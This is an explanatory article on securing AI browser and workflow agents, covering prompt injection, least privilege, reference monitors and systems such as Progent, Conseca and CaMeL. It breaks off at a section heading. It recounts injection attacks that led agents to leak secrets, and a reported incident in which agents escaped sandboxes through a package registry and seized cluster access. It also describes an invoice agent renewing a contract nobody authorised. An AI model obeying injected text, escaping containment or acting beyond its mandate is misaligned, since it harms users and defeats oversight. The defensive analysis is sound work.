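# Security architectures for AI agents that act in browsers and multi-step workflows

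## How agents act in browsers and workflows, and why they are hard to secure

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating for a user. The user might ask it to find a flight or reorder printer toner, and it usually works in a browser where they are already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products of this kind, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Gemini, and found that they differed widely in what they allow the agent to access. Similar agents work inside business software, where they read tickets and invoices, update records and send messages, often as one step in a longer workflow.

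A security architecture for such an agent is everything around the model that determines what the agent can read, what it can do, and what happens when it tries to exceed those limits. Ordinary web security does not provide this because it assumes that a person decides what to click, whereas an agent relies on a model that decides after reading text written by strangers.

### The loop and the harness

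Most agents run in a loop that researchers call ReAct, for reasoning and acting. The model receives the current state and chooses an action, then software carries out the action and returns the result to the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes its coding agent Codex, places this loop "at the heart of every AI agent". *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives the browser version in pseudocode. The software observes the page, passes the goal, history and observation to the model, executes the action the model returns, adds it to the history, and repeats until done.

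In one example from Piet and colleagues, a user wants the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in the shopping cart. The agent first sees a shop's front page and types a search, then sees a list of results and opens one. It reads the specifications and reviews, goes back, and opens another. After several rounds of this, it clicks "Add to cart", sees the item there and stops. At each step, the agent may be given a screenshot, the page's underlying structure, or the simplified outline that browsers prepare for screen readers. Piet and colleagues call this way of working near-sighted because the agent can plan only with the buttons on the current page and can't see the next page's buttons until it clicks.

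A model on its own only produces output, usually text. The harness is the software that connects it to its instructions, its tools and the environment where actions take effect. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as everything through which a model gets its context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its progress and affects the outside world. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the term more narrowly, for the software that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. It classes the instructions and tool descriptions as "scaffolding". The broader definition suits security better because an attacker can exploit flaws in either part.

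In the headphones example, the harness takes the screenshot, sends it to the model with the user's request, turns the model's reply into a real mouse click, and keeps the record of earlier steps. Because the model acts only through the harness, ordinary, predictable software can always refuse a proposed action before it is carried out. Much of agent security consists of using this opportunity well.

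### Why a web page is harder to secure than a tool call

Some agents act through typed tool calls instead of clicks. A typed call names an operation and its inputs, such as a function that adds a given quantity of a product to the cart, and a developer can state its effect before anyone runs it. Piet and colleagues point out that the effect of a click depends on the page. Clicking the same spot on the screen may open a product description on one page and place an order or erase something on another. A rule such as "spend no more than $200" is hard to enforce when the checking software receives only a position on the screen.

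*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and four other institutions, calls this mismatch a semantic gap. People write rules about purchases and private data, but software has to enforce them on clicks, commands and network requests. Conventional computers handle this by enforcing different rules at different layers. The operating system controls which files a browser may write to, and the browser, which has information about websites that the operating system lacks, controls which site gets which login cookie. An agent turns a sentence of English into a mouse click with no layer in between that could enforce the finer rules.

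A single web page can combine content from several sources. A product page, for example, can hold the seller's listing, customer reviews, paid advertisements, the shop's own recommendations, embedded widgets and elements that a human reader never sees. A browser agent can receive all of this in one observation, whereas an agent that works through named tools often takes in outside text through a few identifiable channels. Piet and colleagues note that an attacker on the web can often post content where agents are likely to look, without breaking into the site or the user's computer. Discarding everything written by strangers would not solve the problem, because an agent shopping for headphones needs the reviews to find out which ones are good.

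Typed calls help with only part of this. Suppose the user wants a summary of some reviews. The agent fetches them through a well-defined function, but text inside one review leads the model to call the add-to-cart function next. Both calls are well formed and the shop's software executes them correctly, yet the user never asked to buy anything. Typed calls do give each action a name, so someone can write a rule such as "no cart changes during this task" and a program can check it.

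### Strangers' instructions and the user's authority

The attack in that example is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent does something its user did not ask for. Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it the primary new threat to all agentic browsers. The instructions can be on a malicious site, in a third-party frame inside an otherwise legitimate page, or in user-generated content such as a review.

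Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one continuous stream of tokens (word fragments). Developers can label each part and train the model to respect the labels, which helps. But the labels are also just input, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the page only as data.

Business workflows have the same weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks. In one, a ticket in the issue tracker Jira caused the AI code editor Cursor to leak secrets from the developer's repository and machine. This attack worked only if the developer had switched off the approval prompts. In another, an incoming message caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to search the recipient's private data when the recipient asked for something ordinary, such as a summary.

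The amount of harm depends on what the agent can reach, and a browser agent can usually reach a great deal. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". In a logged-in browser, for example, a bank's site responds because the browser holds a valid session, and nobody has to produce a credential for that particular purpose. An agent in that browser inherits every session. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave's 2025 account of a flaw in the rival browser Comet, Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs the power to open the user's email when the task is to summarise a Reddit discussion. The task clearly doesn't require that power, but the agent usually has it anyway.

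A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for the wrong purpose. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to it. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one to use for which job.

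A browser agent fits this closely, because its authority comes from the user while the suggestion about how to use it comes from a review. Miller and colleagues propose giving the compiler separate keys, one for billing and one for the user's output, and having it use each for its own purpose. They add that this makes confusion avoidable without ruling it out. Separate keys help a compiler considerably because its code is fixed. A planner (the model that decides which actions the agent takes) picks its key after reading the page, so injected text can steer that choice too. Separate keys therefore help less with an agent than with a compiler, though taking keys away from the agent does limit the harm.

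### What the attacker is after

Piet and colleagues distinguish two attacker goals. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the agent take actions outside the user's task. In outcome manipulation, the attacker leaves the task's steps unchanged but alters a value or choice within them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a watch from a well-known brand. A seller's listing hijacks the agent if it gets the agent to open the user's bank account and wire money. If the listing instead gets the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable brand, that is outcome manipulation. The agent has still searched, chosen and paid as asked, but the user has the wrong watch. Hijacking resembles an attacker running arbitrary code, while outcome manipulation resembles an attack that leaves the program intact and changes a number it relies on.

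The distinction matters because a list of permitted actions can exclude a bank transfer from a watch-buying task, but any such list would still allow the purchase of the copy. A further rule can specify the brand if the shop's data has a reliable brand field. No such field exists for "best headphones", so a person or a system has to judge. Outcome manipulation is also not always the less harmful of the two. Piet and colleagues also describe an agent that approves a proposed change to a code repository if a model classifies the change as valid. An attacker who fools the classifier can make the agent approve bad code while it completes exactly the step its user intended.

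Some deception falls outside both goals. Piet and colleagues exclude fake praise for the second-best headphones, which would also mislead a human shopper, but include a review that makes the model ignore the budget and buy a $2,000 pair. They also trust website owners, arguing that a site that attacked its users would damage its reputation. That seems reasonable for a large shop but less so for an agent that browses the open web, and Parker's list of sources begins with malicious sites.

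### Ideas from older systems

Engineers already had to run unreliable programs alongside valuable resources in the 1970s, when many users, some of them possibly hostile, shared one computer. Most of the principles that agent security now relies on date from then.

Least privilege means that each program and user gets only the permissions the job requires. The headphones agent could read one or two shopping sites and change one cart, but it would have no access to email, so an attacker who took it over would gain little.

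A reference monitor checks every security-relevant action and allows or refuses it under a policy, a set of software-checkable rules about which actions and data movements a task permits. As originally conceived, it must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. The second requirement, called complete mediation, is easy to get wrong because it applies during start-up and recovery as well as normal running, and because a remembered approval becomes outdated when the permissions behind it change. An agent that gets approval on one page and reuses it on the next may be relying on an outdated approval.

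The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware. A trusted component is one whose failure would undermine the system's security, which doesn't imply that the component is reliable, and designers want as few of them as possible. For agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor inside the base, and leaves tools and their output mostly outside it.

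Browsers tell sites apart by origin, the combination of protocol, domain and port. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, explains that browsers isolate content from different origins to stop malicious site operators from interfering with benign sites. Under this same-origin policy, an attacker's page cannot read a bank page open in another tab. Even if the attacker embeds the bank's page in their own, the two pages stay isolated unless they explicitly allow contact.

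But the same-origin policy restricts only pages, not users, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into another. An agent with unrestricted use of the browser has the same freedom. If injected text on one page can steer it, the agent can carry data to another site for the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection, and they found this to be true of several of the browsers they tested. Parker, who works on Chrome, similarly argues that an unrestricted agent, once compromised, amounts to a bypass of Site Isolation, the mechanism Chrome uses to keep sites apart.

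### Why the model itself counts as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses these ideas to argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it, at the boundary where its requests become file access, commands, network traffic or saved data. Similarly, an operating system protects its files from a running program without first establishing whether the program is well behaved. Treating the model as untrusted doesn't assume or rule out that it is misaligned, and the security argument should still hold if the model is replaced with another.

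The main reason is that researchers tried for years to make image-recognition models robust to hostile inputs, and attackers kept getting past the defences. The paper reports the same pattern with language models, without a substantial rise in the effort attackers need. A more structural reason is that if the model's own reading of its instructions authorises an action, authorisation is subject to the ambiguity of natural language and can differ from one run to the next. Adding a second model as a guard does not solve this problem, because no precise specification exists of what the guard should allow, and an attacker can tailor inputs against both models. Model training can still substantially reduce successful attacks, and whether far more robust models would weaken the position remains in dispute.

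As evidence, the paper sorts its eleven attacks by the principles they violated. Its summary lists a failure of secure information flow, the rule that sensitive data must not leak to untrusted places, in all eleven attacks, a failure of least privilege in six, and a failure of complete mediation in three. These counts are approximate, because the case write-ups name some violations that the summary omits. Ten of the eleven attacks also come from the published work of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, so they are not a random sample. Sorting past attacks under old principles shows that the principles describe the failures well, but it is weaker evidence that somebody could have built a usable agent that obeyed them.

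A harder objection is that containment will fail as models get better at finding its weaknesses. The paper discusses an incident that OpenAI described in 2026. Agents in internal training and evaluation runs, with some model-level safeguards switched off, used a shared package-registry service (a store of software components) to communicate between separately sandboxed runs and bypass network restrictions. Without direction from an outside attacker, they compromised infrastructure at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

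The paper responds that the registry violated known principles because it could make outside requests on the agents' behalf without a monitor checking them. That is fair, but the same could be said after any escape, since a system that leaked must have had an unguarded path somewhere. Engineers need to find such paths before an escape, which the paper acknowledges is difficult in large, general-purpose services.

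The position also depends on the policy that the reference monitor enforces. Nobody yet has a dependable way to verify that the policy captures what a user meant by a typed request, and the paper lists this among its open problems.

### What an architecture has to provide

The work of building or judging such a system comes down to three requirements: explicit purpose, observable behaviour and continuous enforcement.

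The purpose has to be explicit because an agent, unlike a phone app, has no fixed job. An app's developer can work out its permissions once and present them at installation. An agent gets a new task with each request, so its permissions have to come from the task. If the purpose stays implicit, no software can distinguish a wrong action from a right one. An agent asked to summarise reviews could fill a shopping cart instead, and each call would succeed without breaking any rule.

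An agent's behaviour has to be observable in a form that a person or program can interpret. Chrome's agent details each step in a work log so that the user can watch, pause it or take over. A log of screen coordinates would be of little use for that. Even a readable log of page actions would miss a failure like the one in the ChatGPT app for macOS, another of the eleven cases. Text from an untrusted document or website reached the app's long-term memory, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server with no visible sign in the chat.

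Enforcement has to cover every step of a run and every route by which data can leave. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its list of exempt commands included an ordinary network utility. Text in a code file led the agent to use that utility to send out secrets from the developer's machine.

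## Defining the task and turning it into enforceable rules

A company that has an agent pay its invoices must decide what that job includes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, describes a case where this is easy to get wrong. While processing invoices, an agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoice work can continue. The company may well allow payments to this vendor and of this size, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do.

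An employee would recognise that the renewal is a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional payment software would stop because the renewal doesn't match its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not help, because nobody is attacking the company. The company needs to state the task's limits in a form that software can check.

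### Assessing the agent before writing rules

OpenAI suggests estimating three things for any deployment. The agent's reach is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm it could still do with all enforced controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can cause before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

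Suppose the invoice agent can reach the invoice inbox, the vendor records, the payment system and the vendors' websites, and the payment system rejects any single payment above $5,000. (All figures in the invoice example are invented.) The limit doesn't change the agent's reach. It shrinks the blast radius, but not to $5,000, because the agent could make forty payments of $4,900 in an afternoon, and a $1,200 renewal could bind the company to terms that cost more. The maximum completed effect is therefore a signed contract or a long run of payments, which a team that looked only at the payment limit would miss.

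Only enforced controls reduce the blast radius. Instructing an agent not to sign contracts may improve its behaviour, but it doesn't prevent the agent from signing one. The blast radius also depends on what the agent can read. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, which might still leak through another permitted route.

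### Two quick tests and what they miss

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a faster check for data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because indirect prompt injection can then make it collect the data and send it out. Willison advises removing one of the three, usually the outbound channel. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to ChatGPT users in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. Willison welcomes it in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement.

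The invoice agent has all three capabilities, since it reads vendors' bank details, opens documents from outsiders and sends payments and emails. The test correctly identifies a risk of data theft, but that is the only risk it covers, so it does not apply to the renewal, where no data is stolen.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last capability from external communication to include changing state. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: processing untrustworthy inputs (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C). An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. An email assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work with no real private data, or have a person check each message to a new recipient. An agent can also switch configurations during a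 session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files.

Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, but Willison soon pointed out in an update to *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to anything private. The invoice example shows another gap. If the company filters the inbox so that the agent sees only documents from trusted vendors, the agent has just B and C, and the rule lets it run unsupervised. A genuine reminder from a trusted vendor is still enough to prompt it to renew the subscription. Meta does warn that the rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may confirm a warning blindly. In a test by Anthropic that Willison describes, 1,053 paid participants each saw one clearly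 dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it.

Both tests take minutes and are good at ruling out designs. But they sort agents by capability, so they can't distinguish paying a legitimate invoice from paying for the renewal, since both require the same capability.

### The invoice task as rules

To tell the two payments apart, the company has to write down what makes an invoice payment legitimate. The table does this for an $840 invoice from a paper supplier and a $1,200 renewal of the signing service.

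| Rule | Condition | Paper invoice | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Is on the company's approved list | Passes | Passes |
| Amount | Is at most $5,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Destination | Is the bank account in the vendor's record | Passes | Passes |
| Type of commitment | Settles an invoice that a person has already approved | Passes | Fails |

A payment limit alone allows the renewal, and so do the first three rules together. They cover where the money goes and how much is spent, but the problem with the renewal is what it commits the company to.

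The commitment rule is also the hardest one to check, because a payment tool rarely has an input for "type of commitment". If the agent fills in that field, it may label the renewal as routine. A more reliable version requires each payment to include an invoice number. The checking software looks up the invoice in the purchasing system and confirms that a person approved it, that the amount matches and that nobody has paid it yet. This works only if the agent cannot edit the approval records. It also covers only the payment tool, so an agent that can click "Renew" on the vendor's website, where the company's card is on file, needs a separate restriction there.

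Blocking the renewal would leave the company without a signing service. OpenAI recommends that an agent pause when a legitimate task outgrows its original scope, and that the new action get its own policy decision or approval. Here the agent would report the lapsing subscription to someone with authority to sign. If that person agrees, a time-limited permission for this one renewal is safer than a standing permission for renewals. A company can put these limits in a task token, a short-lived credential tied to the task. OpenAI also separates enforced rules from advisory checks, such as a second model that flags ambiguous cases. Advisory checks help decide what to escalate, but they should never be the only barrier to an action that must not happen automatically.

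### Who writes the rules, and when

An administrator can write rules before any agent runs. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an organisation keep its policies in a central control system that its agents cannot reach. This system sends the rules to a small program beside each agent, which intercepts everything the agent tries to do. The program applies fixed rules where it can and reserves slower, context-dependent checks for questions such as whether a customer's details are appropriate for a particular recipient. An administrator is well placed to set payment limits and lists of vendors, but cannot know in advance what each user will ask an agent to do.

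A site's developer knows which button creates a contract and which one pays a bill. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, uses this knowledge by having websites supply policies, from which a model selects for each task with above 94% accuracy. But the developer's interests may differ from the user's. A company that sells subscriptions, for example, has little reason to make renewals harder. Users know best what they want, but they cannot write detailed rules for every request, and they tire of confirming actions. A model can write rules for each task in seconds, but it may misunderstand the task.

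These sources of rules can be combined. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) ranks fixed policies from organisations, developers and users in order of priority, all above the policy for the current task. A lower-priority policy can never allow a call that a higher-priority one forbids.

Progent consults a lower layer only when the higher one has no matching rule, so two administrator rules that sound interchangeable to most people can have different effects. If the administrator writes "allow payments up to $5,000", the $1,200 renewal matches, and Progent permits it without checking the task's own rule about commitments. If the administrator writes "forbid payments over $5,000" instead, the renewal matches nothing at that level and passes down to the task's rules, which can block it.

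### Progent: rules that shrink unless somebody approves

Progent sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the tool's inputs. When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool, then the allow rules, and blocks anything that no rule covers. By default, the agent receives an error message explaining why a call was blocked, so it can try another approach. A rule can also end the run or involve the user. The check doesn't use a model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

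A model writes the policy for each task from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". The initial policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack, so the agent needs three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict Slack messages to that recipient.

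These changes are dangerous because they depend on what the agent has read. Progent handles each one in stages:

1. A model looks at the request and the latest tool call, but not the result, and decides whether such a call could justify a change.
2. If it could, a model that does see the result proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical formula holds for all possible inputs, compares the new policy with the old one.
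4. If the new policy permits nothing that the old one blocked, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent accepts a new policy P′ without approval only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), so between approvals the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. In the Slack example, an email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose a rule that allows outgoing email, the solver detects the expansion and holds the rule for approval.

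Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of simulated tasks with planted attacks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench (ASB). The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Both benchmarks use fixed attack texts, so the attacker can't revise a failed attempt. Attack success rose only marginally in separate tests with three kinds of attack aimed at the policy updates.

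The main figures come from a configuration that approves every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so they don't test monotonic confinement, which depends on someone being able to refuse an expansion. Most of the protection seems to come from the initial policy, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

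Only 6% of the updates were expansions, which suggests that a reviewer would have little to do. Reviewers may have more to do elsewhere. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy partway through. Real office work probably requires such changes more often.

Under Progent, whether a person is asked about the renewal depends on how the invoice agent makes it. If the agent needs a separate tool for managing subscriptions, adding that tool expands the permitted set, so a person decides whether to allow it. If the agent can renew by sending an ordinary payment, and the policy restricts only vendor and amount, the renewal is already permitted and no one is asked.

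Untrusted content can also influence updates that make a policy narrower. Suppose the initial policy allows payment to any account because the agent has not yet read the invoices. A forged invoice lists the wrong account, and the model tightens the rule to permit only that account. The solver would accept this update because the new rule allows only a subset of the payments allowed before. The update adds no permissions, but it blocks payment to the correct account while still allowing the fraudulent payment. This is why the destination rule in the invoice example refers to the company's own vendor record, which no invoice can change.

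Progent has a more basic limitation for browser agents. It works on tool names and inputs, and Shi and colleagues say it cannot yet handle an agent that clicks on a graphical screen. They suggest restricting clicks to certain regions of the screen in future work. They also exclude attacks that manipulate the outcome using only permitted actions, and the AgentDojo figures leave out two such attacks.

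### Conseca: rules from trusted information only

Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), is stricter about what the rule-writing model may read. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, which in the prototype included email addresses, file names and the date. It never receives the contents of emails or files, so an attacker's message cannot alter the policy.

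For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it, sets patterns that the inputs must match, and writes a short explanation. Developers can show this policy to the user for approval or keep it for a later audit. Ordinary software then checks every proposed action. If it refuses one, the agent receives the explanation and can try something else. In the prototype, the agent can fail up to ten times in a row before it gives up. The agent still reads everything it needs, including untrusted email.

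Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 file and email tasks of their own, and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The security result rests on a single planted email, which asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, in which case the user arguably wanted the messages forwarded. The demonstration is promising but too small for estimating how often Conseca would fail.

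The simple test agent completed two fewer tasks with Conseca than with no policy. Conseca blocked some actions that the tasks didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the agent could not find another way.

Keeping untrusted content away from the policy has a drawback. If a user asks the agent to do whatever their manager's email requests, Conseca has to write the rules without seeing the email. Progent could adapt after reading it, but the change would need approval. For the invoice agent, Conseca's restriction is mostly a benefit, since no vendor's reminder could add a renewal to the rules. But the model still has to produce a rule against new commitments from only a request to pay this month's invoices. Conseca also judges each action separately, so a rule that permits one email would permit any number of them. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave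 rules over whole sequences of actions to future work.

### Letting rules change through an approver

Xiang and colleagues argue that rules often have to change during a task. In one of their examples, a user asks for last week's sales data, and the agent finds that the billing system has retired the address it planned to use. The agent will keep failing if it cannot change its plan. In another, a developer asks for a fix to a crashing service, and nobody could have listed the log file that holds the evidence in advance, because the agent learns which file it is only while working on the task.

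The same fixed rule can also block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. Xiang and colleagues discuss a bank-transfer rule from CaMeL, a system that settles the agent's plan before the agent reads outside content. Roughly, the rule permits a transfer only if the recipient comes from the user and is allowed to see the transfer's details. It would block the payment when a user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account details are in an attached invoice, which is nearly everything the invoice agent does. But it would not protect the amount. If a user asks the agent to repay Joe for some flowers, and the agent looks up the price online, injected text could inflate the figure.

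Their proposed architecture adds a component that reviews changes. It works as a loop:

1. An orchestrator, usually a language model, writes a plan for the task and a policy stating what the agent may do.
2. A plan and policy approver, usually another model, reviews both. It can return them with objections or put a question to the user.
3. An executor turns the next step of the plan into a concrete action.
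4. A policy enforcer, acting as the reference monitor, allows or blocks the action.
5. The result goes back to the orchestrator, which may propose a new plan or policy. Any such change returns to the approver.

Injected text could also manipulate a model that approves changes, so Xiang and colleagues give the approver only a structured record of the task so far and the proposed change, never the web page or email. The approver decides only whether the user's task justifies the change. For the invoice agent, the proposed change might be to add a twelve-month renewal of a signing service subscription for $1,200. The approver can detect that this adds a contract to a task about paying approved invoices, and it can refer the change to a person. If the payment system merely moves to a new address, the approver can allow the change without involving anyone.

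Xiang and colleagues prefer a simple rule to a model's judgement where the rule is enough. The system could trace each instruction the agent intends to follow to its source, then block any that came from outside content or ask the user about them. If frequent questions would annoy the user, the agent could state before opening a source whether it expects to find instructions there, as it would in a software installation guide but not in an invoice.

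An attacker may still be able to affect which change the model proposes and how it explains it, because the model that describes the change has usually read the untrusted content or a result that depends on it. A vendor number and an amount leave less room for this than a sentence of justification. Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model in this role rules out a complete guarantee, and they aim to make attacks difficult. Their position paper reports no tests of the architecture, so there are no results yet to compare with those of Progent or Conseca.

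They also criticise Progent, which they cite under an earlier title, for giving raw tool results to the model that updates its policy. In the revised version, the updating model still reads those results, but the solver prevents it from widening the policy unnoticed. The remaining weakness is whoever approves the expansions. The kind of approver that Xiang and colleagues describe could do this and pass only the doubtful cases to a person.

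A better model would not resolve every ambiguous request. If a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, the word may mean emails with a deadline within a day or emails with a particular label, and only the user knows which. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the user about such ambiguities at the start of a task and learn from the answers, so that it asks fewer questions over time.

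### When the model misreads the task

Enforcing a rule correctly doesn't help if the rule is wrong, and mistakes in rules can be hard to see. One of the policies that Tsai and Bagdasarian print to illustrate Conseca contains several. The user, Alice, wants the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. According to the model's explanation, each reply must go to someone on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com", whether or not it is on the list. The pattern also doesn't mark where the address must end, so it would accept a longer domain that begins with "work.com". And the rule requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, so it would block a reply to an urgent message titled "Server down".

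Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, perhaps automated ones, to check that the explanations match the rules. They suggest that models could write their explanations in a structured form, which software could compare with the rules. This should catch the mismatch over the email list, but not an explanation based on a misreading of the request.

Progent's results also show errors in generated rules. When different models wrote the rules, attack success on AgentDojo ranged from 1% to just under 5%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Attack success there fell to 0% when people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules, so in these cases the enforcement worked but the model lacked information.

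*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent includes a type checker and a tool that finds overlapping conditions, but that its guarantees still depend heavily on correct and complete policies. Such tools can find a malformed rule or two conflicting rules, but not a missing rule, which is the problem in the invoice example.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says a full check would have to show that the written request and the formal policy allow the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. The paper calls this mutual entailment. A policy fails if it permits something the request doesn't, such as the renewal, or blocks something the request covers, such as the reply about the server. According to the paper, systems that translate ordinary language into policies typically use a model for the translation and never validate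 the result.

Nobody can run the full check today, because ordinary language is ambiguous and any automatic judge of its meaning will sometimes be wrong. The paper divides the problem into three parts, all of them open research problems. Grounding means fixing what the words refer to, so that software could determine whether something is an "approved invoice" or a "new commitment". Checkability means limiting the form of the request, the policy or both until the two can be compared reliably. For instance, a company could have staff start invoice runs by filling in a form with fields for vendors, dates and totals instead of writing a sentence. Synthesis means building translators that turn requests into policies, with a known limit on how far the policy can differ from the request, including when the request changes midway.

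Until then, a team can test a policy on examples before trusting an agent with money. OpenAI advises checking that authorisation decisions match the expected outcomes. For the invoice agent, the examples might include an ordinary approved invoice, the same invoice a second time, an invoice with a changed bank account, and the renewal. Someone who understands the business should decide the right outcome for each example before the test runs. The method covers only the cases people think of, and a team focused on payments could easily leave out the renewal.

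## Fixing the sequence of actions before the agent reads the web

A policy limits what an agent may do, but the agent still chooses among the permitted actions after reading untrusted text. Several research groups have proposed designs that remove this choice. A planner that sees only the user's request writes the whole sequence of steps in advance, and ordinary software then carries it out. Text on a web page can't add a step, because no model chooses steps after the page loads.

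### From two models to a program

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools, because the design assumes that hostile text may take it over at any moment. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. It stores the result of each step and gives the privileged model only the name of the variable that holds it.

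Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller runs it and stores the email as `VAR1`. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize `VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to display `VAR2`. The privileged model, which has access to the tools, never receives any of the email's text. Willison lets the controller return an answer to the privileged model only if the answer comes from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that it is on the list.

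Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a further flaw. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which never reads the notes, then sends the document to the attacker.

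DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from. Bob's address comes from the untrusted notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A rule can then allow emails to trusted recipients and require the user's approval for any others.

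CaMeL therefore protects the user with a program that fixes which actions can happen and rules that restrict the values those actions use. But somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and users who are asked for approval too often start approving everything.

CaMeL's planner also writes the whole program before any data comes back from the outside world. Willison's privileged model never saw the untrusted text, but it could still choose steps one at a time.

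A system can plan first and still lack this protection. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes designs in which a planner fixes the main steps and a reactive agent works out how to do each one. If that agent reads live web pages and chooses its own clicks, hostile text can steer it within the step. Giving it only the tools for the current step limits the damage. For example, an agent adding up costs would have a calculator but no way to send email.

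### The headphones task as a program

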